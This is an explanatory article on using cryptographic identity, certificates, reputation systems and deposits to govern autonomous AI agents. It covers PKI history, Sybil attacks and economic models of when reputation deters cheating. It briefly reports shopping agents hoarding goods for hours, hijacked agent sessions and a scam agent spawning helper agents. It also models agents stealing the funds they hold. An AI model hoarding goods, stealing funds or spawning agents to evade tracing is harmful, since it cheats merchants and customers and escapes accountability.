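# Reputation markets and verifiable identity for governing autonomous agents, and why public-key infrastructure for individuals has struggled

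## What are verifiable identity and reputation, and what problem are they meant to solve?

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that takes actions such as buying, messaging or signing with little step-by-step direction from a human. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and whom others can hold responsible for it. Several proposals for governing such agents combine verifiable identity with reputation. Verifiable identity is a cryptographic means of showing which agent is acting, or who stands behind it, in a way that strangers can check. Reputation is a record of past conduct that future counterparties can consult, so that bad behaviour now leads to lost business later. A reputation market is an arrangement in which good standing earns business in this way, or in which people sell assessments of others' conduct or back those assessments with money.

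Both tools are meant for dealings between strangers. A company that runs all the agents in a system can inspect them, change them or switch them off, so it has little need for either tool. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report funded by the Australian government, distinguishes three settings by how much common governance the agents share. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, as in a marketplace. In the third, which the report calls open environments, agents work through public infrastructure with no central authority, and some already meet unknown counterparties there. An online shop that receives an order from an unfamiliar agent is in the third setting. It has no control over the agent's design or instructions, and can only decide whether to deal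 with it.

In the autumn of 2026, many shops restricted purchases by AI agents. Meta had launched a personal agent, Muse, in September, and within weeks more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up. Reporters at the technology site The Verge then tested Muse agents on The RealReal, a seller of second-hand luxury goods whose customers can hold an item for 20 minutes by putting it in their cart. The agents held items for hours, so nobody else could buy them. *Online Shopping Platforms Turn Against Third-Party AI Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the shop responded by making it harder for shopping agents to log in, fill a cart and check out. The article also lists retailers that do not let agents complete purchases, others that block some agents, and an airline, Delta, that does not yet let them buy tickets. Amazon blocked Muse entirely. *Amazon Brings Down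 the Hammer on Meta's Muse AI Agent* (Gil, 2026) quotes an Amazon spokesperson, who said that outside shopping applications should "operate openly" and respect a shop's decision whether to take part.

Measures like The RealReal's apply to all agents, so an agent that buys one handbag and pays for it meets the same defences as one that hoards the stock. Parvez (2026), in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*, notes that sites also sometimes block an agent because they mistake it for a scraper, a program that copies pages in bulk.

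Part of the problem is that websites struggle to tell one automated visitor from another. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft standard by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, describes the weaknesses of the usual methods. A visiting program can send its name in a line of text, but anyone can send the same line. A site can go by the network address a request comes from, but agents often run on rented cloud machines, whose addresses belong to the cloud company and may carry a history from earlier tenants. An agent and a site can agree on a shared password, but the agent would have to do this in advance with every site on the internet. The draft aims only to let a site recognise that it is dealing with the same party as before, without any prior arrangement between the two.

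### One purchase, from start to finish

Suppose a customer, Marta, asks her agent to find a used camera for no more than 400 euros. A company called Larkspur runs the agent, as it does for thousands of other customers. The agent finds a camera at a small online shop that has never heard of Marta or Larkspur.

The agent first signs its order using Larkspur's key pair, which is two mathematically linked numbers. The private key is kept secret and used to make signatures, which anyone with the public key can check. The software feeds the order and the private key into a signing algorithm, which returns a signature, a string of characters that matches only that key and that exact text. If someone alters the delivery address on the way, the signature no longer matches the order.

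This protection covers only what the signer included in the calculation. Meunier and Major require a signature to cover little more than the website's name and the address where the signer publishes its keys. Anyone who captured such a request could reuse its signature with a different order at the same website until the signature expired. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. For a purchase, the agent should also sign a digest of the order, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. The draft makes this optional, since most automated traffic only fetches pages.

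The shop now has to decide whether to trust what it has received, which makes it the relying party. It runs the order, the signature and the public key through a checking algorithm. If the check passes, somebody with the matching private key signed this text. The shop still doesn't know whose key it is, because anyone can generate a key pair in a moment for free.

The classical answer is a certificate. Gutmann, in *PKI*, traces it to Diffie and Hellman, the inventors of public-key cryptography, who imagined a central directory where users would look up one another's public keys. Such a directory would have been a bottleneck and a tempting target, and nobody could have communicated securely while it was down. In 1978 Kohnfelder proposed signing each entry so that users wouldn't have to trust the directory. A certificate authority checks a claim, such as "this public key belongs to Larkspur",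 and signs a statement confirming it, which is the certificate. The certificate can be stored anywhere, even on an untrustworthy server, because tampering would invalidate the authority's signature. Larkspur's agent can send it along with the order. The shop checks it with the authority's public key, which it must already have and have some reason to trust.

A public-key infrastructure (PKI) is the set of authorities, rules and software that issue, distribute, check and cancel certificates. Browsers rely on one every time they open a secure website. Certificates for individual people never became as widely used.

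A certificate can go bad before its expiry date. A thief may have copied Larkspur's private key, or Larkspur may have closed. The authority then cancels the certificate, which is called revocation, and the shop has to find out. In the standard model the authority publishes a list of cancelled certificates and the shop looks for Larkspur's on it. Gutmann compares these lists to the booklets of cancelled card numbers that credit card companies sent to merchants in the 1970s. (In the model as Gutmann lays it out, the relying party fetches the certificate, then the list, compares the two, and checks the signature on the message last. The order matters less than doing all of it.)

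The shop now knows that the order is intact and that it comes from Larkspur, whose certificate is still valid. It knows nothing about how Larkspur's agents behave, so it consults a reputation system, a set of rules for collecting reports of past conduct and showing them to future counterparties. The reports might cover how often Larkspur's agents paid, how often their customers later disputed the charge, or how long the agents held goods they did not buy. A shop can keep such a record for itself, or many shops can pool theirs. Developers have also begun to build open registries. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes ERC-8004, a standard for agents on public blockchains that pairs an identity registry with a reputation registry.

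The shop finds the record acceptable, takes the payment and sends the camera. It then files its own report, so the next shop Larkspur contacts has one more entry to consider.

Some schemes use certificates differently. In Meunier and Major's draft, the signed request contains a web address where the agent's operator publishes its public keys. The website receiving the request fetches the keys from that address and treats the address as the agent's identifier. The secure connection to the address still depends on a certificate, but no authority vouches for the agent. The August 2026 version of the draft also defines no revocation mechanism. If a key leaks, the operator removes it from the published set, but each website that has stored a copy of the keys continues to accept the leaked one until it refreshes that copy.

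### Four questions that a signature seems to settle

People often treat four questions about agent identity as one: which key signed, who holds the key, what the holder may do, and how the holder has behaved. A valid signature shows only which key signed. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature in their draft scheme proves that a holder of a key published at a certain address signed the covered parts of the message. They leave the website to judge who operates the agent, whether it is benign and whether anyone authorised the request.

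To learn who holds the key, the shop needs a certificate or an equivalent, which is only as reliable as the checks behind it. Gutmann describes the "Which John Smith?" problem, in which several people share a name and the relying party cannot tell whose certificate it has found. One project found people in a single department with the same first, middle and last names. It added the last four digits of each person's social security number, which made the names unique but useless for searching, since outsiders could not guess the digits. A company's name may be unique without identifying any real person behind it. In *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, the payments consultant Birch (2026) calls an agent's credential "a well-signed statement about nobody" if the chain of authority behind the agent starts with a shell company.

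A shop often does not need a customer's legal name. A pseudonym, a lasting name that does not reveal who its bearer is, may be enough to recognise a returning customer. The web address in Meunier and Major's scheme can serve as one. Gutmann notes that users of PGP, an email encryption program, could pick any identifier and mostly picked an email address, which worked reasonably well because it meant something to the people they wrote to. Birch argues that a merchant wants to be sure of a few facts (that the buyer is real, is over 18, holds this payment card and agreed to this purchase) and under European data protection law should not seek everything else.

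Authorisation determines what the holder may do. Nothing in the camera purchase so far has established that Marta asked for a camera. In Gutmann's example, a bank that knows for certain that a request comes from Bob must still decide whether he may move $1,000 out of a particular account. Certificates in X.509, the dominant format, bind a key to a name but cannot express such a permission. A rival design called SPKI let the issuer write the permission into the certificate, for instance a right to withdraw up to a fixed sum per day from one account. SPKI would suit Marta's case well because her instruction had a limit of 400 euros. A principal's signed grant of limited authority to an agent is called delegation.

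This gap already exists in agent commerce. Birch says that a merchant must now ask which agent placed an order, whom it acts for, and whether that person told it to do so. Visa and Mastercard have both begun to register agents, which Birch welcomes, but registration with a card network does not by itself prove who the principal is or what the principal has authorised. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents in commerce, finds the same limit in the signatures and account credentials that agents show one another, which convey nothing about an agent's capabilities, authorisation level or operating policies.

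Conduct is a separate question, which only a record of past conduct will help answer. A shop can answer any one of the four questions correctly and still get another wrong. If a thief copies Larkspur's private key, the shop will correctly identify the key but be wrong about who is using it. If Larkspur's own agent misreads Marta's request and orders a lens for 900 euros, the shop will be right about the key and its holder, but Marta will not have authorized the order. At The RealReal, the agents did what the reporters had told them to do, through a feature that The RealReal offered to its users. The objection was to how the agents used that feature, and a check of keys and permissions would have let them through.

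### Why a record needs an identity, and an identity a record

A report of bad conduct has to attach to an identity that persists. If it attaches only to a cryptographic key, the culprit can generate another. Dropping an identity with a bad record and starting again under a new one is called whitewashing. Meunier and Major accept that their protocol does not prevent this, since an agent can abandon its web address and set up another. The protocol is meant for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

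Honest operators also have to change keys from time to time. If a website identifies an agent only by its key, a new key makes the agent a newcomer and its good record is lost. A lasting identity has to survive the replacement of every key it uses, so the draft ties identity to the web address. The operator publishes the new key beside the old one and later withdraws the old one, while the address stays the same.

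Reputation also depends on counting reports from different parties, so it becomes unreliable when one party can easily create many identities. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many to gain influence. For example, a seller with two complaints and no praise could generate fifty keys, buy from itself with each and file fifty good reports, making 96 per cent of its reports favourable. *SoK* describes this as a way to manipulate reputation systems and also mentions wash trading, in which a party trades with itself to create the look of real business. Lasting pseudonyms don't prevent this, since the seller can maintain fifty of them. The system needs some assurance that different names belong to different parties, or at least that each extra name takes money or effort to create. This applies as much to raters as to the parties they rate. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* cites a line of research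 which holds that reputation means little unless the reviewer is credible.

Identity is also of limited use without reputation. If the shop had known Larkspur's registered name and street address, it would have known where to send a complaint about the camera order, but it would have had no better idea whether a complaint was likely. Meunier and Major's protocol does not define how trust is built up or held, and it gives websites no way to share their assessments of an agent with each other.

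The two tools also have to refer to the same party. Larkspur's signature covers thousands of customers, so if one of them uses the agent to hoard cameras, the bad report counts against Larkspur and therefore against Marta. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, has raised this problem. It says that sites see the agent but never the person behind it, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. One remedy is a "Hashed User ID", a code that serves as a pseudonym for the customer and lets a site act against a single account behind a shared agent. The shop could then refuse the hoarder and keep serving Marta without learning either customer's name.

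## Who has proposed governing agents through identity and reputation, and what exactly do they propose?

Reputation markets come in three forms. In the first, a good reputation works as capital, as when Larkspur's clean record wins it orders. In the second, auditors or rating firms compete to sell their judgements of others. In the third, a party puts money on its own or someone else's conduct, as when Larkspur posts a deposit that it loses if its agents cheat. People in the field call the deposit a stake and its forfeiture slashing.

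One scheme can combine track records, outside assessments and deposits, but each has a weakness. A good record deters cheating only while future business is worth more than the gain from cheating. An assessor may take the fee and skip the inspection, and someone has to decide when a deposit is forfeited.

### Merchant courts and digital pseudonyms

In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) asked how medieval merchants could trust partners they might never meet again. Their example was the Champagne fairs, a centre of European trade in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. A merchant could sell poor cloth and leave before the buyer noticed, and a judge at the fair could not seize goods in a distant city. Gossip would deter cheats if everyone knew how everyone else had behaved, but a large community could not keep track.

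To solve this, the paper models a judge who keeps records. Before a deal, each merchant pays the judge to say whether the other has any unpaid judgments. If neither has, they trade. A merchant who is then cheated can appeal, at a further cost, and the judge awards damages. Nobody can force the cheat to pay, but the judge records the unpaid judgment, and later merchants who ask about the cheat refuse to trade. Only merchants who paid for the initial check may appeal, which gives them a selfish reason to keep checking.

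The damages must at least equal what the cheat gained and cover the victim's cost of appealing, but they must be less than the cheat's future trade is worth, or the cheat will leave. In one worked case, cheating pays seven times as much as an honest deal, and an appeal costs three times the profit on an honest deal. Merchants in the model still stay honest if they value profit on the next trade at nine tenths or more of the same profit today. The paper also shows that the system can survive some threats by a judge to blacken honest merchants' names unless they pay bribes.

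Whether the fairs worked this way is disputed. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, found that public courts enforced contracts there. The counts of Champagne ran four tiers of courts, and by the 1260s their fair-wardens could confiscate goods and fine or imprison people. Exclusion was also a sanction, but rulers imposed it. After Piacenzans kidnapped and robbed some Italian merchants in 1242–43, the count threatened to ban all of Piacenza's merchants unless the victims received compensation. The economic model may still be sound, but the fairs are poor evidence that reputation can replace a state.

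The cypherpunks, a group of programmers and activists who hoped that cryptography would protect people from governments, wanted to do without the state. *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (May, 1988) predicted that people would make contracts online without ever learning each other's legal names, and that reputations would matter far more than credit ratings did then. *Reputations* (May, 1996) explains the idea with restaurants. A good name brings customers, and a person who recommends a bad restaurant loses some standing too. May called this standing "reputation capital" because its owner can in some sense spend it. The post also mentions a market in restaurant evaluators, as well as escrow agents and bonding, so it touches on all three kinds of reputation market. May also advises caution when a single deal is worth much more than the profits expected from later ones.

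May's traders were people using pseudonyms. Also in 1988, Mark Miller and Eric Drexler published their papers on agoric computing, named after the Greek marketplace, in which programs would trade processing time, storage and services with one another. Proposals for AI agents combine these two ideas by having software trade under a lasting identity, to which its record is attached.

### What the AI proposals would register

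The proposals differ on what should have the identity. The novelist David Brin would give it to the AI itself. In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (WIRED, 2023), he argued that every AI above some level of ability should have a registered name and a "Soul Kernel" held in the memory of one particular computer. The AI could do most of its work elsewhere, and anyone dealing with it could query that computer to confirm which AI it was. Brin wanted a physical anchor because he expected clever AIs to forge purely digital identities. Less capable AIs would need a registered AI to vouch for them.

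Brin's AIs would also police one another, since he expects only AIs to be fast enough to catch other AIs cheating. An AI that exposed a rival's misconduct might earn extra memory or processing power. People, companies and other AIs would refuse to deal with any AI that had no valid kernel. A court could take the kernel away, or the computer's owner could disown the AI. Brin declines to say how the courts would work, which is a serious gap because a scheme that rewards accusations needs a reliable way to reject false ones.

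*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes IDs for a much smaller unit, the instance, which is roughly one chat session between one user and one AI system. Two sessions with the same system can behave differently, for example because an attacker has hijacked one of them. The deployer, the company that runs the system, would issue each ID. The ID would link to the system's documentation, a database of past incidents, and any agents that the instance had created or that had created it.

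Those links matter most when an agent splits its work among other agents. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user tells an agent to run a telephone scam, and the agent creates helper agents at several AI companies. The telephone service records each helper's ID with its calls. When victims complain, investigators follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Services could also block a malfunctioning agent by its ID and alert the deployer, which could shut it down. The paper recommends only limited experiments, in which agents without IDs could still use services. It does not resolve how people who run agents on their own computers, with no deployer, would get an ID.

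*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes two further tools. Identity binding ties an agent to a person or company, as a licence plate ties a car to its owner. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private until someone had good reason to ask for it. Certification lets an auditor or another party vouch for a claim about the agent, such as how it handles sensitive information. The paper discusses reputation much less, and mentions a system of reviews for agent IDs only as a question for further research.

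The paper also warns about paid assessors. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often made no checks. Edelman found in 2009 that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one. Untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a certificate that was easy to get.

Reputation has a larger role in two papers from Google DeepMind. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe it as a collection of signed credentials. After a successful sale, a marketplace would give the selling agent a signed statement confirming it. The agent would show the statement to later buyers, who would check the signature and decide whether they trusted that marketplace. Agents with good records could charge more. Each agent, or its owner, would control its own identifier without relying on a central authority, so its record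 could move with it between platforms. Regulators could revoke credentials, and the law might even ban deals with unregistered agents. An agent that holds its own credentials has no reason to show unfavorable ones, so buyers would still need another source of complaints.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes stricter rules, to guard against the risk that many agents of limited ability might together form a system with general intelligence. Agents would be kept in a controlled market, largely separate from the open internet. To enter, each agent, including those created by other agents, would need a public key in a central directory, tied to the verified legal identity of its owner. Before taking on high-stakes work, an agent would have to leave a deposit. If an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit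 would go to the injured party or to an insurance pool. The market could also revoke the agent's credentials and examine its past transactions.

"Know Your Agent" schemes borrow from the "know your customer" rules that require banks to check who their customers are. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes five checks, including who operates the agent, which legal person is ultimately responsible for it, what it can do, what it is allowed to do, and who can pause it or dispute its actions. Monitoring continues after these checks because an agent may acquire new tools or switch to another model. The principal remains legally accountable throughout.

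*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes one such scheme, KYAPay, which puts verified identity and payment details into a single token so that an agent can sign up with a new service and pay it in one step. Marta's agent could have used such a token at the camera shop. Since proof of identity does not reveal past conduct, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) separates the identity check from a "Profile", a limited claim about the agent's reliability.

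All of these checks assume that somebody is responsible for the agent. *The Agent Economy* (2026) instead proposes agents that have identities independent of any human operator, hold their own money and build up reputations on a blockchain, the kind of public ledger on which the ERC-8004 registries also run. A customer cheated by such an agent might have nobody to sue, so the main restraint on the agent would be the risk of losing its good reputation.

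| Proposal | What gets an identity | Who issues it | Who keeps the record | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, in WIRED | Each highly capable AI | Undecided; a host computer holds the kernel | Undecided; AIs report one another | Refusal to deal |
| Chan and colleagues, *IDs for AI Systems* | Each instance | The deployer | An incident database linked to the ID | Restricted service, blocking, shutdown |
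| Chan and colleagues, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* | Each instance, with a link to a person or company where needed | Left open | Left open; an intermediary could hold legal names | Refusal to deal, legal action |
| Tomašev and colleagues, *Virtual Agent Economies* | Each agent | The agent or its owner; others sign its credentials | The agent holds its credentials | Revocation, exclusion |
| Tomašev and colleagues, *Distributional AGI Safety* | Each agent, tied to its legal owner | A central market directory | The market's directory and transaction logs | Revocation, loss of deposit |
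| Know Your Agent | The agent and the legal person behind it | Varies by scheme | Firms that check and monitor the agent | Suspension, claims against the principal |

Most of these sanctions shut an agent out altogether, but *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes more gradual restrictions. It treats reputation as an agent's public history and trust as a private threshold that each client sets for the task. An agent with little trust could still work, but only on small transactions and under compulsory oversight. The camera shop might accept a new agent's order for a lens cap but refuse its order for ten cameras.

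### Official plans in 2026

Official plans have concentrated on identity. In August 2026 Douglas Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, told a conference that AI agents had upset the government's "Zero Trust" approach to security, which requires users and devices to prove who they are at several levels and gives them only the access they need. But agents need broad access to work independently. Cossa said the answer had to "start with a common identity system", which US agencies do not have. His office planned to begin testing identity tools that autumn, according to Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026).

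The article describes the requirement, in the reporter's paraphrase, as a digital "birth certificate" for people, devices and agents. The plan concerns the government's own systems, so it would help an agency decide which data an agent may see but would not help an online shop dealing with a stranger. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, has begun work with a wider reach. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* notes that one of its centres has opened a project on identity and authorisation for agents, and that agent identity is also on the agenda of NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative.

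### The case for the approach

Supporters stress that outsiders can use identity and reputation to govern agents without looking inside the model. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues argue that regulating visible transactions is easier than aligning an opaque process inside a machine. Chan and colleagues compare training an AI to training a driver, and their own proposals to traffic lights and speed cameras. Both groups also want safer models. The market that Tomašev and colleagues propose would admit only agents that had already met standards for alignment and resistance to attack.

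The approach could also work across borders. A shop may have no practical way to sue a foreign operator, but it can refuse the operator's next order, and so can every other shop that sees the record. Similarly, the judge in Milgrom and colleagues' model could not reach merchants once they had gone home. Governments may still be needed. The count of Champagne could credibly threaten Piacenza because he controlled access to the fairs, and *Distributional AGI Safety* calls for harmonised international standards.

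Finally, many parties can share the work of enforcement. Brin argues that a refusal to do business can spread much faster than a parliament can legislate. Chan and colleagues point to HTTPS, which encrypts connections to websites. It gradually became the norm without a central body enforcing it, as browsers warned people about sites that lacked it.

Shared enforcement depends on people doing work that mostly benefits others. A shop that reports a bad agent has already lost its money, and its report mainly protects other shops. Milgrom and colleagues deal with this by having the judge award damages to those who complain. Brin would pay AIs for their reports, and the DeepMind scheme could pass a forfeited deposit to the injured party. The plain signed credentials in *Virtual Agent Economies* offer no such payment, so victims gain little by recording a complaint, even though agents have good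 reason to collect praise.

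## When does a reputation keep someone honest?

A reputation keeps a trader honest when the future business it would lose by cheating is worth more than the gain from cheating. That depends on how much the trader can take at once, how much it earns by behaving well, how heavily it discounts later income, and how quickly it can start trading again under a new name. Economists have studied this trade-off for decades, mostly with human sellers in mind, and online marketplaces provide evidence of how real buyers and sellers behave.

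### The basic calculation

An example with invented figures shows how these quantities interact. Suppose a purchasing agent handles 100 euros of customers' money in each period and keeps 5 as a fee. Its operator values income one period later at 95 per cent of income today, partly because the business might end before then. If the operator stays honest, the expected fees are worth 5 + 5 × 0.95 + 5 × 0.95² + … = 5/(1 − 0.95) = 100 euros today.

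The operator could instead keep the 100 euros it is holding. Customers will then avoid its name, so it pays K for a new identity, waits k periods without income until customers trust the new name, and then earns 5 euros a period again. The resumed business is worth 100 × 0.95^(k+1) today, because it starts k + 1 periods from now. Cheating is therefore worth 100 − K + 100 × 0.95^(k+1) and honesty is worth 100, so cheating is more profitable if K is below 100 × 0.95^(k+1).

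If customers trust the new name at once, a new identity would have to cost at least 95 euros to keep the operator honest. If they take 20 periods to trust it, that minimum falls to about 34 euros. On the internet, a new identity often costs almost nothing. An operator who could replace its name for free and resume business at once would do best to steal in every period, which would be worth 2,000 euros instead of 100.

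The example is a hard case for reputation, because one theft yields as much as a lifetime of honest work. If the fee were 10, the honest business would be worth 200, and a wait of 13 periods would deter theft even if new identities were free. The calculation also assumes that customers always notice a theft and that whoever controls the agent weighs money this way. It does not address whether an AI agent itself responds to sanctions.

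### Why honest newcomers pay

Customers cannot tell a cheat with a new name from an honest business on its first day, so they have to impose the 20-period wait on both. The wait cuts the value of an honest newcomer's business from 100 to about 36. Even with the wait, a new identity must cost 34 to deter theft, which leaves the honest newcomer with about 2.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) proved that some loss of this kind is unavoidable when people can change names freely. Their model pairs players at random in each period. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If one cheats a cooperative partner, the cheater gets 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, they get nothing. After each period, some players leave and new ones replace them. Everyone can look up the full history of every name, but anyone can switch to a new name for free.

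If names were permanent, a mild punishment would be enough to keep people honest. Whoever met a cheat in the next period would cheat in return. This fails when names are free, because the cheat can come back as a newcomer. In theory the players could still keep order by agreeing to end all cooperation for good as soon as anyone cheats. But people make mistakes, such as pressing the wrong key, and a few enjoy causing trouble, so in a large market somebody would break the agreement in almost every period and cooperation would collapse.

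In the arrangement that survives, newcomers "pay their dues". Established players sometimes cheat them, and newcomers put up with it because they will later have an established name of their own. A cheat who starts again under a new name has to go through this again, which removes the profit from cheating. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large market with occasional mistakes, no other stable arrangement does substantially better. An established name has to be worth more than a new one, and the least wasteful way to create the difference is to transfer something from newcomers to established players. A slow start, in which newcomers handle only small deals, wastes more because nobody receives what the newcomers give up.

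The loss in their model is modest. If a share α of the players leaves in each period, the average payoff falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), a loss of about 5 per cent when one player in ten leaves and about 14 per cent when one in four does. The dues can be small because cheating gains a player only as much as one extra honest deal. In the purchasing example, the gain from a theft exceeds the period's fee by 95, which is 19 times the fee, so newcomers have to give up far more.

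Newcomers to real markets often get worse terms than established traders. eBay sellers sometimes waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, but shipped to established buyers immediately. People who traded cards for the game Magic online expected a trader without a record to send first. Distrust can also drive people away. After a hoaxer deceived an online support group for parents of premature babies, the members agreed to prove to a coordinator that they really were such parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

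The proof relies on assumptions that often fail in real marketplaces. It assumes that every player sees a complete and accurate history, with no false or missing reports. It also assumes that players do not know when they will leave. A seller who plans to quit next week has little future income to lose by cheating, even if its reputation is valuable.

### Entry fees and one name per person

One of two remedies Friedman and Resnick considered was to charge for each new name, which would make the dues explicit and let everyone trust newcomers from the start. But a given sum matters more to some people than to others. In one of the paper's examples, wealthy players value money at a hundredth of what it is worth to poor ones, so a fee high enough to deter the wealthy from cheating keeps the poor out. More generally, the best available fee will often exclude some honest people and still fail to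 deter the richest cheats.

The other remedy is a name that each person can obtain only once. An intermediary issues it using a blind signature, so the intermediary never learns which name went to whom. In Friedman and Resnick's illustration, a woman writes her chosen pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks that she has not applied before and signs the unopened envelope. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter. She takes the letter out and can use it to prove that she holds no other pseudonym of this kind. In the digital version, the pseudonym is a new public key, which she hides by multiplying it by a random number.

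People could still take part without a once-only name, but others would treat them with suspicion, so in the model everybody uses one. Newcomers no longer need to pay dues, because nobody can discard a once-only name and get another. But a cheat might persuade other people to apply on its behalf, and an intermediary that watches when new names appear could guess whose they are. Someone must also decide how widely each name applies. If one name covers a person's whole life online, a bad record follows that person everywhere, but so do private facts such as membership of an Alcoholics Anonymous group.

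The scheme also assumes that every person already has a key pair tied to a real identity, because otherwise the intermediary could not tell who had applied before. Friedman and Resnick acknowledged in a footnote "some practical difficulties" in setting up public-key infrastructure for individuals.

### How a better reputation can make cheating more tempting

In Friedman and Resnick's model, every deal is the same size. In practice, a better record usually attracts more business, which leaves more to steal. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) analyse this problem for AI agents on public blockchains, though the mathematics would apply to any seller who can abandon a name.

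The model describes a reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1. The level is how favourable the ratings are, and the maturity is how much evidence supports them. The amount of business an agent attracts depends on both. In the simulations it equals the square root of their product, so an agent with perfect ratings but a maturity of 0.01 attracts a tenth of the business it would with a maturity of 1. In each period the agent either works honestly and earns a fee, or takes some of the money in its care and falls back to a worse reputation.

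A stronger reputation therefore increases both what the agent can steal now and what it would lose later. To see which effect is larger, Gatta and colleagues examine the case in which reputations change very slowly and there is no deposit. Suppose the agent can steal a share θ of the money it handles, charges a share f as its fee, and discounts each later period by a factor β. A stronger reputation makes cheating more tempting if θ is greater than f/(1 − β), the discounted sum of the fee over all future periods.

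The purchasing agent is exactly at the threshold, because it can steal everything, so θ is 1, and 0.05/(1 − 0.95) is also 1. If its business doubled, the possible theft and the value of honesty would both double. If its fee were 4 instead of 5, honesty would be worth 80 and a theft 100, and doubling the business would widen that gap from 20 to 40. With a fee of 6, doubling the business would increase the advantage of honesty. A long clean record is thus poor protection where fees are low and the agent holds large sums. An agent with a thousand good reports may still risk them by stealing, particularly if the next order is a big one.

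The model also gives a reason to wipe out an offender's record. Suppose an agent with a perfect level and full maturity steals once, and its new rating counts for a tenth of its level. The level drops from 1 to 0.9, and under the square-root rule the agent keeps about 95 per cent of its business. It would lose much more if it had to restart from almost nothing. In most of the simulations, cheating was profitable in fewer situations when offenders had to restart under a new identity than when they could continue under the old one. If a marketplace averages a theft into a long list of good ratings, its best-established members can cheat and lose little business.

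### Deposits and what they cost honest agents

A stake that the agent loses after proven misconduct directly makes cheating more expensive. In the purchasing example, it has the same effect as the identity cost K, except that an honest operator eventually gets it back. Friedman and Resnick mentioned such bonds in 2001 but saw an advantage in plain entry fees, which need no central authority to decide who has misbehaved.

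Gatta and colleagues calculate how large a stake would make theft unprofitable even for an agent that ignored the future. As a share of the money handled, it is

(θ − f − R/V) / (1 − a)

where R is the fixed cost of starting again, V is the most business an agent can attract, and a is what it costs to lock up one euro for one period. (The formula leaves out the cost of doing the work well, which makes honesty slightly less attractive.) For the purchasing agent, with R at zero and a at 0.01, the answer is 0.96. It would have to deposit 96 euros to handle 100.

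A fee that deters the same theft is harsher on honest newcomers because they never get it back. The table continues the invented example and shows what an honest newcomer's business is worth under four arrangements, each just strict enough to make theft unprofitable.

| Arrangement | Value left to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|
| Pay 95 for an identity and start at once | 5 |
| Pay 34 for an identity and wait 20 periods | About 2 |
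| Deposit 96, when locking up money costs 1 per cent a period | About 81 |
| Deposit 99, when locking up money costs 4 per cent a period | About 21 |

The last two rows differ only in the cost of capital. A large company can borrow cheaply or already has idle cash, but the cost of the deposit may absorb most of a small operator's fee. Gatta and colleagues point out that the cost also depends on the asset. Locking up money the agent could otherwise lend out is expensive, while a deposit that earns interest is much cheaper.

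A stake also makes each unit of business less profitable, so an honest agent in the model has less reason to work hard for future customers, and the quality of its service falls or at best stays the same. If capital is expensive enough, a larger stake can even make cheating relatively more attractive to a busy agent, although in the slow-changing case it never turns an honest agent into a cheat. Gatta and colleagues conclude that a market should set stakes only as high as needed to deter theft.

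The formula often sets a higher stake than necessary because it does not account for reputation, which also deters cheating. In one simulation, agents could steal 70 per cent of what they handled and charged a fee of 6 per cent. The formula gives a stake of about 61 per cent for that case, but 30 per cent was enough to remove the incentive to cheat at every level of reputation.

These results come from a theoretical model in which every theft leads to a penalty. If a market penalized only half of all thefts, the purchasing agent's deposit would have to rise to about 190 euros, nearly twice the money the agent handles. The model also leaves out false accusations, dishonest raters and chance.

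### What happened when people rated each other

The auction site eBay is the most studied test of the theory. Buyers there normally pay before the seller ships, so the seller has more opportunity to cheat. After a sale, each side could rate the other as positive, neutral or negative. Each listing displayed the seller's score, the number of people who had left positive ratings minus the number who had left negative ones. Many early studies found that sellers with higher scores got higher prices, but those sellers might also have written better descriptions or offered better goods.

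Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, avoided this problem by having one dealer sell under several names. The dealer, a co-author who traded in vintage postcards, had a score above 2,000. He made up 200 pairs of similar lots, and a random device assigned one lot in each pair to his established name and the other to one of seven new names. The service was the same throughout. In the 198 usable pairs, buyers were willing to pay 8.1 per cent more for lots sold under the established name. Under that name, 63 per cent of lots sold, compared with 56 per cent under the new names.

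The 8.1 per cent estimate is uncertain, with a margin of error from just below zero to nearly 19 per cent. Some of the premium may also have come from past customers who knew the dealer. People who had left him feedback before accounted for 24 per cent of the bidding on his established listings and 11 per cent on the new ones, counting each bidder once per lot.

Even so, the result fits the prediction that newcomers pay dues. It is harder to say whether the premium was large enough to keep sellers honest. At the median price of $14.99, it came to $1.23 a lot, so a seller who took one payment and kept the postcards would gain about as much as the premium on twelve later lots. If one theft destroyed the premium, a dealer who sold dozens of lots a week would lose more than that within a week. Resnick and colleagues had no data on how many times a seller could cheat before buyers stayed away.

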